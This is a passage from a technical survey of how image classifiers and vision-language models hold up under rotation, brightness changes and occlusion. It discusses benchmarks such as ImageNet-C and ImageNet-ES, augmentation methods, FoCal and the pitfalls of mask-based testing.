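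A pixel attack adjusts thousands of values, and earlier work found that its searches usually end at similarly high losses wherever they start. A rotation attack adjusts only three, so a gradient search can more easily get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. But three values are few enough to search exhaustively, which is impossible for pixels. A tester should therefore use a grid, or at least a handful of random angles, and should distrust any claim of rotation robustness that rests on a gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack put worst-case accuracy at 63%, while a grid search put it below 3%.

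Testing a classifier at a grid of angles, however fine, proves nothing about the angles in between. A classifier that is right at 4 and 6 degrees may be wrong at 5. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer stays the same at every angle in a range. The proof must also cover interpolation, because interpolation mixes pixels differently at each angle.

### Whether the filling is to blame

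Engstrom and colleagues ran two controls to test whether cropping and black corners caused the errors. In the first, they surrounded each picture with a black border, so that no part of it left the frame, and trained new classifiers on the bordered pictures. Accuracy fell further, though it should have recovered if cropping had caused the errors. At the worst angle, the standard classifier scored 12.44% on CIFAR-10 and 23.81% on ImageNet, about half the scores without the border. They give no reason for the drop. Perhaps the border exposes the whole tilted outline of the picture, which the classifier had only seen upright.

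The second control, on CIFAR-10, filled the gaps by mirroring the picture at its edge. Under random rotations and shifts, the standard classifier scored 66.42% with mirrored filling and 60.76% with black. In the worst case, it scored 5.37% with mirrored filling and 8.08% with black, so removing the black did not help. The main results put the same classifier at 2.80% in what appears to be the same black-filled test. A coarser grid in the control would explain the difference. A gap of a few points between two worst-case figures is weak evidence unless the grids are identical.

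The filling matters more for classifiers trained on rotated images. One trained with black corners scored 59.87% on the grid with black corners but 40.55% with mirrored ones. Another trained with mirrored corners scored 53.95% with mirrored filling and 41.46% with black. Evidently, these classifiers partly learned to cope with a particular filling. A tilted camera fills the corners with more of the scene, so neither filling shows exactly how accurate a classifier would be in use. A fair test of a classifier trained on rotated images should use at least one filling that did not appear in its training.

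### Training on rotated images

The obvious remedy is to augment the training data by rotating and shifting each image at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a stricter version, called worst-of-10. Each time an image comes up in training, the program makes ten random versions, runs the classifier on all of them and trains it on the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long. The table gives their results for rotation alone, with both methods trained on the same range of angles as the test.

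| Images and training | Upright | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 91.14% | 76.33% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.33% | 81.82% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% |

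On CIFAR-10, random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy under rotation. On ImageNet it seems a poor trade-off, because it lowers accuracy on upright photographs by 10 points and raises worst-angle accuracy by about 2. The ImageNet classifier trained this way was more accurate on randomly rotated photographs than on upright ones. Nearly all its training images had black corners, so photographs without them may have been unfamiliar. Worst-of-10 training avoided the loss on upright photographs and raised worst-angle accuracy by 16 points. Adversarial training on pixel changes brought no comparable gain on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

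Augmentation also requires choosing the right transformation and range in advance. Singhal and colleagues point out that the range is usually a guess, that too much augmentation can reduce accuracy on some classes, and that classes with few training images benefit less. Retraining a very large model is also expensive, so several methods leave the model unchanged and alter how each new image is handled.

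### Correcting the image when it arrives

Voting is the simplest of these methods. Engstrom and colleagues made several copies of each incoming image, rotated each by up to 15 degrees and shifted it by up to 5%, and took the classifier's most frequent answer. Against the full grid of rotations and shifts, voting raised the standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 31.42% to 40.21%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by almost 3 points. On MNIST, voting lowered the standard classifier's accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. Voting worked best when combined with worst-of-10 training, where the best ImageNet classifier reached 56.45% and the best CIFAR-10 classifier 81.52%.

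Singhal and colleagues try to turn the image upright before classifying it. Their program, FoCal, makes eight copies of the image at steps of 45 degrees. It gives each copy a score $E$ that should be low for typical-looking photographs, and passes the copy with the lowest score to the classifier $f$:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} E(t(x)), \qquad \text{answer} = f(t^*(x))$$

The score combines measurements from two large models. CLIP measures how clearly the copy resembles one of the known classes. The second measurement is the error Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise, makes when removing noise from the copy. This error tends to be smaller for ordinary-looking pictures.

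FoCal works much better than averaging the answers for rotated copies. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, CLIP scored 65.4% alone, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with FoCal. Averaging does worse because it includes all eight copies, most of which are still at an awkward angle.

FoCal sometimes turns an upright photograph the wrong way. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on randomly turned photographs from 49.0% to 62.4% but lowered it on upright ones from 73.3% to 64.4%. It therefore improves this classifier's overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the photographs arrive at a random one of the eight angles and the rest arrive upright. For CLIP, which gained 6.9 points on turned photographs and lost 1.9 on upright ones, the threshold is about 22%. Singhal and colleagues suggest running FoCal only when an image seems to need it. In a preliminary experiment, they could tell upright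 from turned images 95% of the time by comparing each image with copies turned 90 degrees either way. The amount of computation remains a problem, because FoCal runs CLIP once and Stable Diffusion about five to ten times on each of the eight copies before the classifier starts.

Rotation-equivariant networks are designed so that their internal maps of edges and shapes turn with the picture. A final step discards the orientation, so the network gives the same answer at every angle. Singhal and colleagues describe these networks as effective for a fixed set of rotations in the plane. On a pixel grid, the maps turn exactly with the picture only for quarter turns, because all other angles need interpolation. Giving the same answer at every angle is not always desirable, because a network that ignores orientation can't tell a 6 from a 9.

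### Turning the object instead of the picture

All these tests rotate the image rather than the object in it. When an object turns in space, some of its surfaces disappear and others come into view, so the new image contains information that the old one lacked. No formula can produce the new image from a single photograph, so to test this kind of rotation, testers need a 3D model or several photographs of the same object.

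In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 27,540 computer-generated images of 17 objects. They turned each object around one of three axes and placed it on two natural backgrounds and a grey one. To make sure that the pose caused the errors, they chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. Accuracy in the other poses was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than in these near-upright views, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points depending on the network.

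Architecture and training objective made little difference to robustness, but the amount of training data did. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images, and its training also included rotated images. It was very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated entire images but less so when they rotated only the object, so augmenting with rotated images does not fully solve the problem of rotated objects.

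The background accounts for some of this difference. Most networks were slightly more accurate when the object turned within the image plane than when it turned out of it. When the background turned with the object, the best networks improved, perhaps because object and scene matched again, but most of the weaker ones got worse, possibly because they had relied on upright scenery to guess the object. Rotating whole photographs therefore tests both object and scene recognition. For objects turned in space, accuracy was lowest around 90 degrees, so the difficulty doesn't simply grow with the angle.

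Abbas and Deny also combined rotation around all three axes with changes in the object's size. For most networks, they could predict accuracy on the combination by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. A network that is right 80% of the time under rotation and 70% under resizing would be right about 56% of the time under both. The best network scored only 75% on the combination. If the product rule holds more widely, testing one shift at a time makes a classifier look safer than it will be when several occur together.

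Accuracy fell less on real photographs. The CO3D collection contains images from videos that people filmed while walking around household objects. On about 10,000 of these images, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on both. However, walking around a chair never shows it upside down, so these images include fewer unusual views than the 3D models do.

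People recognize objects in unusual poses more accurately than vision networks do, provided they have enough time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed images of 51 objects to people and to five leading vision networks, with two names to choose from for each image. The networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on unusual poses, where people scored 98.9% and guessing would give 50%. The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had already got wrong. On the remaining unusual poses, the five networks still scored only 80.0%. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they scored 69.8% on the unusual poses, close to the networks' 67.1%.

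### Newer models

Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2024, which answer questions about images in words. On objects in unusual poses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% and GPT-4o 84.8%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about as well as people, so not all large models share this weakness. We can't tell from this test why Gemini did so well, because little is public about its training.

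More recent tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise the rotation itself, which is a different skill from naming a rotated object. Qiu and colleagues showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. On photographs, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.3%. On sketches, the figures fell to 84.8% and 73.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, recognised 0.5% of the true pairs of photographs because it answered "no" to almost every pair. It may still be able to name the object in a rotated photograph. Qiu and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether two images showed the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other.

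Two tests of rotation in space, neither of which measures classification, show a similar gap between detecting a change and accounting for it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that 12 vision-language models detected that an object had turned around its vertical axis 87.8% of the time on average, but systematically failed to estimate the angle. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), the models had to recognise a place from a new viewpoint. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in every trial with the original viewpoint and in 31% of those with a new one. The score for new viewpoints depends heavily on the difficulty of the alternatives, and it rose to 55% when the wrong places lay farther from the right one.

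There is some direct evidence that rotating an image can still change how a vision-language model describes it. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a herder with horses under a clear sky, which Google's Gemma-3 identified correctly. When the photograph was rotated 270 degrees, the model described a grieving man in front of a corral of sheep under an overcast sky. One photograph is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

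Rotation also affects at least the internal features of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Qiu and colleagues compared the features of upright and rotated letters and characters. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then diverged, most strongly in DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that most models lose the information needed for these problems in their last layers, although DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, keeps more of it. Neither finding translates directly into accuracy, because a classifier built on these features can assign quite different features to the same class and does not need information about the angle.

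The older results still hold for conventional classifiers. In the 2025 tests by Singhal and colleagues, a ResNet-50 lost a third of its accuracy when photographs were rotated by random multiples of 45 degrees. CLIP lost 13%, so newer training has reduced the problem without removing it. These are averages, and the worst cases remain severe. When Singhal and colleagues tested a version of CLIP on the least favourable view of each computer-generated object, it was right only 12% of the time. FoCal raised this to 62% by generating other views of the object and choosing the most typical one.

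The older figures are a poor guide to the large vision-language models of 2026. Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to human accuracy in 2024, but it only had to choose between two names for an object shown without a background. Anyone who wants to use a current model on tilted images would do better to test it on their own photographs at a small set of angles.

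## Measuring accuracy under brightness change

Unlike rotating an image, changing its brightness needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners to fill. However, programmers use the word "brightness" for several operations, which affect colour and detail differently.

### Four ways to brighten a pixel

The table shows what four common operations do to an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Image software usually clips the results, replacing any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0.

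| Operation | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Add 0.3 | 1.10, clipped to 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 1.20, clipped to 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gamma correction with exponent 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Add 0.3 to the value channel | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Adding a constant to every channel makes the colour paler. For example, it can reduce red from four times as strong as blue to twice as strong. Multiplying the channels by a constant preserves their ratios until one channel reaches 1. Gamma correction raises each channel value to a power. Exponents below 1 brighten the picture and exponents above 1 darken it, but pure black and full intensity don't change.

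ImageNet-C uses the last operation. The software first converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, defines value as the largest of the three colour channels, which is 0.8 here. Adding 0.3 gives 1.1, which the software clips to 1. When it converts the pixel back with the same hue and saturation, all three channels grow by the same factor, 1/0.8 or 1.25, so the pixel becomes a brighter orange.

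Adding a constant $c$ to a pixel's value $V$ multiplies its red, green and blue channels by $(V+c)/V$ as long as nothing is clipped, and this factor is much larger for dark pixels. With $c = 0.3$, a nearly black pixel of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04 becomes 0.35, 0.28 and 0.28, which makes its reddish tint visible. ImageNet-C only adds to the value, so it tests brightening but not darkening.

Programming libraries differ in the same way. In Tensorpack, a library for training neural networks, the brightness operation adds a random number to the pixel values, with optional clipping. The version from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, multiplies them by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. By default it draws a separate factor for each colour channel, so it changes the colour as well as the brightness. A test result is hard to interpret unless the tester gives the formula and the size of each step.

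### Where detail disappears

Clipping erases differences between bright pixels when a tester brightens an image. Adding 0.3 turns every channel value of 0.7 or more into 1, so a feather at 0.75 and its highlight at 0.95 become identical, and no later correction can recover the difference. Subtracting 0.3 likewise turns every value of 0.3 or less into 0. Brightening may remove nearly all the detail from a white bird on snow but very little from a black dog.

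Darkening an image by multiplication doesn't clip any pixels, but rounding the results loses detail. Ordinary image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying by 0.25 and rounding turns both 100 and 101 into 25, and leaves at most 65 of the 256 levels. Multiplying by 4 afterwards turns both pixels into 100. Gamma correction also merges some levels. With an exponent of 0.5, levels 251 and 252 both become 253.

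Darkening a picture loses detail only if the program rounds the pixel values to whole numbers, as it would when saving an ordinary image file. If it passes the decimals straight to the classifier, a picture at a quarter of its brightness keeps all its detail. Testers should therefore round darkened images before classifying them. It would also help to report what share of pixels each severity level clips, because a classifier can't be expected to recognise an object that has turned into a white patch.

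### What input normalisation cancels

Most classifiers normalise an image before the first layer, and it is easy to assume that this removes brightness changes. The usual method does not. It subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, both computed once from the training images. If every pixel value $x$ rises by $b$, the result is

$$\frac{x+b-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{b}{\sigma}$$

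Dividing by a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.25$ during input normalisation turns a brightness offset of 0.1 into an offset of 0.4 at the first layer. Some classifiers only divide the stored pixel values by 255, which doesn't remove the offset either. Many networks apply batch normalisation between layers, but after training it normally uses stored averages from the training data, so it doesn't adapt to a dark photograph.

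Normalising each image by its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ does cancel two of the four operations. If the software multiplies all pixel values by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$, the mean becomes $am+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{x-m}{s}$$

With per-image normalisation, a classifier receives exactly the same input after a constant is added to every pixel, provided that no values were clipped or rounded. It will therefore look almost perfectly robust in a test that adds small constants. It could still fail under gamma correction or a change to the value channel, because both change the relations between pixels. Per-image normalisation also discards the overall brightness, which is a disadvantage if brightness helps to distinguish two classes.

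### Contrast and real light

Contrast is the size of the differences between pixels. A common way to reduce it is to pull every pixel towards the image's mean: $x' = m + a(x-m)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. If the mean is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.5, the orange pixel becomes 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35. The picture's average brightness stays the same, but the differences between its pixels halve. Adding a constant moves the average and leaves the differences unchanged until clipping starts. Multiplying changes both, so a "brightness" test that multiplies by 0.25 also tests a severe loss of contrast.

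Multiplication is nevertheless the closest of the four to dimming the light. A camera sensor's reading is roughly proportional to the light that reaches it. Before saving the picture, the camera compresses the readings, roughly by raising them to the power 1/2.2. With the camera's settings fixed, halving the light therefore multiplies the saved values by about $0.5^{1/2.2}$, or 0.73.

Photographs taken in dim light are also noisier. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe shot noise as a consequence of light arriving in discrete units. If a pixel collects 10,000 of these units on average, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%. If it collects only 100, the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Software that darkens a well-lit photograph reduces the noise along with the brightness, so the result is much less noisy than a real photograph taken in the dark.

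A classifier that handles all four operations in the table could still fail under shadows or coloured light. A shadow darkens part of an object and creates an edge that isn't part of the object's shape. No single offset can reproduce this effect. A warm lamp multiplies each channel by a different factor. With factors of 1.1, 1 and 0.7, the orange pixel becomes 0.88, 0.40 and 0.14.

### Results on everyday photographs

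Standard ImageNet classifiers remain fairly accurate under the brightness change in ImageNet-C. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports the average accuracy over the five severity levels for a ResNet-50 trained in three ways.

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.23% | 69.75% | 44.49% |
| With added Gaussian noise | 74.25% | 66.87% | 35.78% |
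| AutoAugment | 77.25% | 74.06% | 56.56% |

The standard network loses 6.5 points of accuracy under brightness change and almost 32 under contrast change. These figures are averages over severity levels, so the loss is presumably larger at the strongest level. Training with noise makes both results worse, although it helps a great deal against noise.

AutoAugment trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because both changes appear in the benchmark, but it still halved the accuracy loss under brightness change, to 3.2 points. The network may have been trained on similar changes, though, because AutoAugment's original list also includes operations such as histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's pixel values, and the paper doesn't mention removing those.

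On the small photographs of CIFAR-10-C, brightness change lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points for the standard network and 0.6 for the AutoAugment network. Milder settings for small images may explain part of the difference. In YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes a copy of the ImageNet-C code, speckle noise at the highest severity has a strength of 0.6 for large images but 0.2 for images up to 32 pixels wide. "Severity 5" can therefore refer to different strengths even within one family of benchmarks.

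Training on other corruptions did not improve accuracy under brightness change. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption except the one being tested. Under brightness change, these networks scored 94.07%, slightly below the standard network's 94.93%. Under contrast change, the same procedure raised accuracy from 82.25% to 90.15%. The standard network had little room to improve under brightness change, which may fully explain why the training didn't help there.

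Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 that made 57 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's on brightened photographs and 55 for every 100 on unaltered ones. Nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet under brightness change therefore came from its higher general accuracy.

The obvious remedy is colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness and colours of training images. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* (2022) compared 2,200 models using labels that describe how photographs vary, for example in pose or brightness. Colour jitter made models more robust to differences in colour and brightness but less robust to differences in pose. The reason isn't obvious, since changing colours doesn't alter an object's shape. Anyone who adds colour jitter should repeat the rotation test afterwards.

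### A classifier that fails

The result was much worse for a classifier of plant diseases. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd. It classified 99.57% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then applied five kinds of image damage, each at five severities.

| Damage | Average over five severities | Strongest severity |
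|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91.85% | 67.81% |
| Blur | 90.40% | 64.06% |
| Darkening | 65.88% | 23.21% |
| Noise | 63.37% | 20.16% |
| Brightening | 56.40% | 23.85% |

Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The 23.85% is for the strongest severity and ImageNet's 69.75% is an average, so comparing them would be unfair. On average, brightening lowered this network's accuracy by 43 points and the standard ImageNet network's by 6.5. Even the mildest brightening lowered this network's accuracy by more than 9 points, to 90.21%.

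Some of this gap may come from the range of brightness tested. Mandal and colleagues number the severities from 1 to 5 but don't state how much each one brightens the image, so their mildest step could be as strong as one of the higher steps in ImageNet-C. They also didn't check whether an agronomist could still diagnose the brightest images. If the spots on a leaf have turned white along with the rest of it, we can learn little about the network from its failure.

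The classes in this task are also easier to confuse. A dog and a fire truck differ in shape, which stays visible after a good deal of brightening, whereas a healthy leaf and a diseased one can have the same outline and differ only in small marks or some yellowing. Suppose a green leaf has red, green and blue values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and a yellowed one has 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. Adding 0.4 to every channel and clipping at 1 gives 0.7, 1 and 0.6 for the green leaf and 1, 1 and 0.7 for the yellowed one. The two leaves now have the same green value. The green leaf's red value is now 0.7, the same as the yellowed leaf's before brightening, so a network that uses a high red value to detect yellowing would misdiagnose it.

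Mandal and colleagues also believe that the network relies on colour and texture, which would explain why it tolerates compression and mild blur. The results fit this explanation but are only indirect evidence for it. Testing the network on greyscale images, or on images with altered hue and unchanged brightness, would measure its reliance on colour directly.

The training images probably matter at least as much as the task. Mandal and colleagues photographed the plants under controlled light that kept out direct sun, then evened out the brightness between sessions. During training, they varied the angle, size, position and contrast of the images but not the brightness. The training images therefore had almost no variation in light, whereas the ImageNet photographs come from many cameras in many places. Mandal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the controlled light. They suggest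 adding brightness changes during training but leave this for later work, so nobody yet knows how much of the loss it would prevent.

The problem did not show up in accuracy on their test set. Removing all augmentation raised that accuracy slightly, from 99.04% to 99.20%, because the test images came from the same controlled set-up as the training images. A developer who looked only at this score would have removed what little variation the training contained.

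### Photographs under controlled light

A few benchmarks change the light in front of a real camera. Eunsu Baek and colleagues made the first, ImageNet-ES, for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They photographed ImageNet pictures on a monitor with the room light on and off. A screen emits its own light, so room light changes its appearance less than that of a real object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes the successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, for which they photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

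Both benchmarks also vary the camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that each scene has five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combine three shutter times from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, three apertures from f/5 to f/16, and three sensor sensitivities from ISO 250 to 16000. Without clipping, the brightest combination would record about 160,000 times as much signal as the darkest. Many of these photographs must be nearly black or nearly white, so a classifier's average accuracy over all 27 settings is a poor estimate of its accuracy on a camera with automatic exposure.

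The way pictures are printed and photographed can affect accuracy more than the light does. For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 pictures from ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them in four new set-ups. They used five light levels, from 1% to 100% of a studio lamp's range, and tested the same 12 classifiers on the old and new photographs.

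| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Random manual setting | Best manual setting for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 31.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 37.4% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 56.4% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 58.9% | 95.8% |

With automatic exposure, accuracy on the same 20 pictures ranges from 28% to 88%. The original photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the camera may have set its exposure for the large white page around each small picture, which would leave the picture too dark, but they couldn't confirm this without the uncropped photographs. Differences in lamps, cameras and printing could also contribute. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can't handle poor light.

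The results for the large prints suggest that dim light alone need not reduce accuracy much. A camera with automatic exposure compensates by collecting light for longer or amplifying the signal, and with this compensation the classifiers averaged 86 to 88% across all five light levels. However, the camera was on a tripod and the pictures didn't move. With a moving object, a longer exposure would cause blur, and more amplification would make noise more visible.

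Larger and newer models did better, although the newest of the 12, DINOv2, dates from 2023. With automatic exposure on the small prints, a ResNet-50 scored 20% and the largest DINOv2 model scored 89%. On the large prints, the scores were 70% and 95%. Even the DINOv2 model scored only 53% on the original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs.

Augmentation showed a similar pattern. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 64% on the small prints, more than three times the ordinary version's score. On the large prints it was only one point ahead, at 71%. The light levels were the same for both sizes, so most of its advantage on the small prints probably came from coping with lost detail. On large prints photographed at random manual exposures, it scored 48% and the ordinary version 40%, which is better evidence that augmentation helps with badly exposed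 photographs.

Another possible remedy is to adjust the camera to suit the classifier. Lens, a method from Baek and colleagues, picks the exposure at which the classifier is most confident. On the 20 original photographs, it raised average accuracy from 28% to 49%. In all four new set-ups, however, it did slightly worse than the camera's automatic exposure, so the earlier gain seems to have depended on how badly exposed the original photographs were.

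Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects, all scale models, lit from the front, from behind and by reflected light. Average accuracy was 62.5% with automatic exposure and 51.4% with Lens. Choosing the best of 288 manual settings for each case gave 97.9%, but this figure is probably too high. They chose each setting knowing the right answer and counted any of 118 dog breeds as correct for the model dog, so a classifier had many chances to be right by luck.

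## Measuring accuracy under occlusion

Covering part of an object removes some of the detail that identifies it, as clipping does in an overexposed photograph, but the covering also adds something new to the picture. A classifier may mislabel a dog behind a fence because too little of the dog is visible or because it responds to the fence.

In the simplest tests, testers cover part of each photograph with a rectangle of grey, black, noise or texture. In patch removal, they divide the picture into a grid of squares and blank out some of them. Testers also paste cut-outs, such as a plant or a person, over the target. Photographs with a real object in front of the target are more realistic, but they rarely come with an uncovered version for comparison.

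### Fifteen percent of what

Laugros and colleagues gave the size of their square masks as 5% to 15% "of the image size", which could refer to the side or the area. In a square image 224 pixels wide, a mask with 15% of the image's side length is about 34 pixels wide and covers 2.25% of the area. A mask that covers 15% of the area is about 87 pixels wide and hides nearly seven times as much. A test report therefore has to state whether mask size is a percentage of the image's side or its area.

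How much of the object a mask hides usually matters more than how much of the image it hides. If a dog fills 30% of the picture, the 34-pixel mask can hide at most 7.5% of the dog. If the dog fills only 4%, the same mask can hide more than half of it. In either case, the mask may land on the background and hide none of the dog. To control how much of the object the mask hides, the tester needs the object's outline. A bounding box is a poor substitute for the outline of something like a bicycle, because most of the box is background.

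Benchmarks define occlusion severity differently. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests pose estimation on OccludedPASCAL3D+, which has levels with 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% of the object hidden. In *OASIC*, a study of car photographs, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) define severity as the share of the whole image that is hidden. Results at "60% occlusion" therefore can't be compared between the two.

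The mask's position matters too, because covering a dog's face probably lowers accuracy more than covering its back. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, removed patches at random, from the foreground first or from the background first. They used another network, DINO, to locate the foreground. Their foreground percentages refer to foreground information rather than pixels, and half of that information may lie in a tenth of the picture.

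### Lost evidence and false evidence

A tester can separate errors caused by hiding part of the object from errors caused by the mask's appearance by changing the mask's filling but keeping its shape and position. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of uncovered photographs, 80% with grey masks and 55% with masks of leaves in the same places. The appearance of the leaves accounts for 25 of the 35 percentage points lost. The other 10 come from the missing evidence, or from the grey if that also misleads the classifier. The tester can also mask only the background, which leaves the whole object visible. Any additional errors must then come from the filling or the missing background.

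To compare fillings, Gijzen and colleagues trained a classifier based on DINOv2 to tell 196 kinds of car apart, then covered the cars with irregular masks filled with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or grey did. Maps of the regions that influenced the classifier showed that these regions stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey masks but often moved to the covered parts under vegetation and rubble, which may explain the lower accuracy.

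This effect depends heavily on the network. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested networks on 23 object classes, mostly animals, after training them only on uncovered examples. The table shows accuracy on uncovered objects and on objects with more than half their area hidden. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and compute how the patches relate to each other.

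| Network | Uncovered | Black box | Zebra-striped box | Pasted object | Real occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% | 59.4% |

Filling the occluded area with zebra stripes instead of black lowers DeiT's accuracy by 39 points and Swin's by 2. Both are transformers, so the general type of network doesn't predict how much a texture lowers accuracy. One of the 23 classes is "zebra", so stripes may be more misleading than other textures.

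Covering parts of an image with plain black can also mislead a network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's answers shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like. Lost evidence is unlikely to explain this shift, because the answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the picture gone, most of the network's answers had nothing to do with the object.

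Transformers can be tested without filling in the hidden area. They convert each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and the tester can delete tokens before the network processes them. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the tester has to fill the hole with something. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the transformer often kept its original answer after losing the tokens for large parts of the picture, and when its answer did change, it was usually to a related class. The researchers also retrained the ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares blacked out, and its answers then changed much less often. The standard ResNet-50's answers therefore seem to have changed mainly because the black squares were unfamiliar.

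*On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021) argues that common measures of occlusion robustness are biased because the masks themselves add information. Marcu (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, proposes a measure called iOcclusion to make comparisons fairer.

### What patch removal shows about transformers

Removing patches from an image reduces some networks' accuracy far more than others'. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 was right 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, was right 70% of the time. The larger DeiT-B was right 37% of the time with 90% of the picture blacked out.

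These figures make transformers look far better at handling occlusion than they are. The ResNet-50's score includes the crossword effect. DeiT's usual training also includes random erasing, which fills a random rectangle of each training picture with noise, so missing regions were more familiar to it. When objects are really covered, as in the table above, ResNet-50 loses 32.5 points and DeiT loses 28.8. DeiT is still more accurate on these covered objects, mostly because it was already more accurate on uncovered ones.

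The black squares also lined up exactly with the transformers' patches, which real occluders would not do. A fence of vertical wires, each 2 pixels wide, with one wire every 16 pixels, would hide 12.5% of the picture but cross every 16-pixel patch. Black squares that hide the same 12.5% can leave seven of every eight patches untouched.

Kassaw and colleagues tested whether such "diffuse" occluders are harder by comparing Swin with people on objects covered by solid grey boxes or thin grey lines. Swin came close to human accuracy on solid boxes but fell well behind on lines. With 70 to 90% of the object hidden, the type of occluder made a difference of about 9 points. In a second experiment, they scattered grey squares of different sizes over the objects. Squares of up to 4 pixels hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 or 16 pixels. Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide,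 so larger squares are more likely to hide whole patches and leave others uncovered. Only five people took part in each experiment, with 50 images each, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

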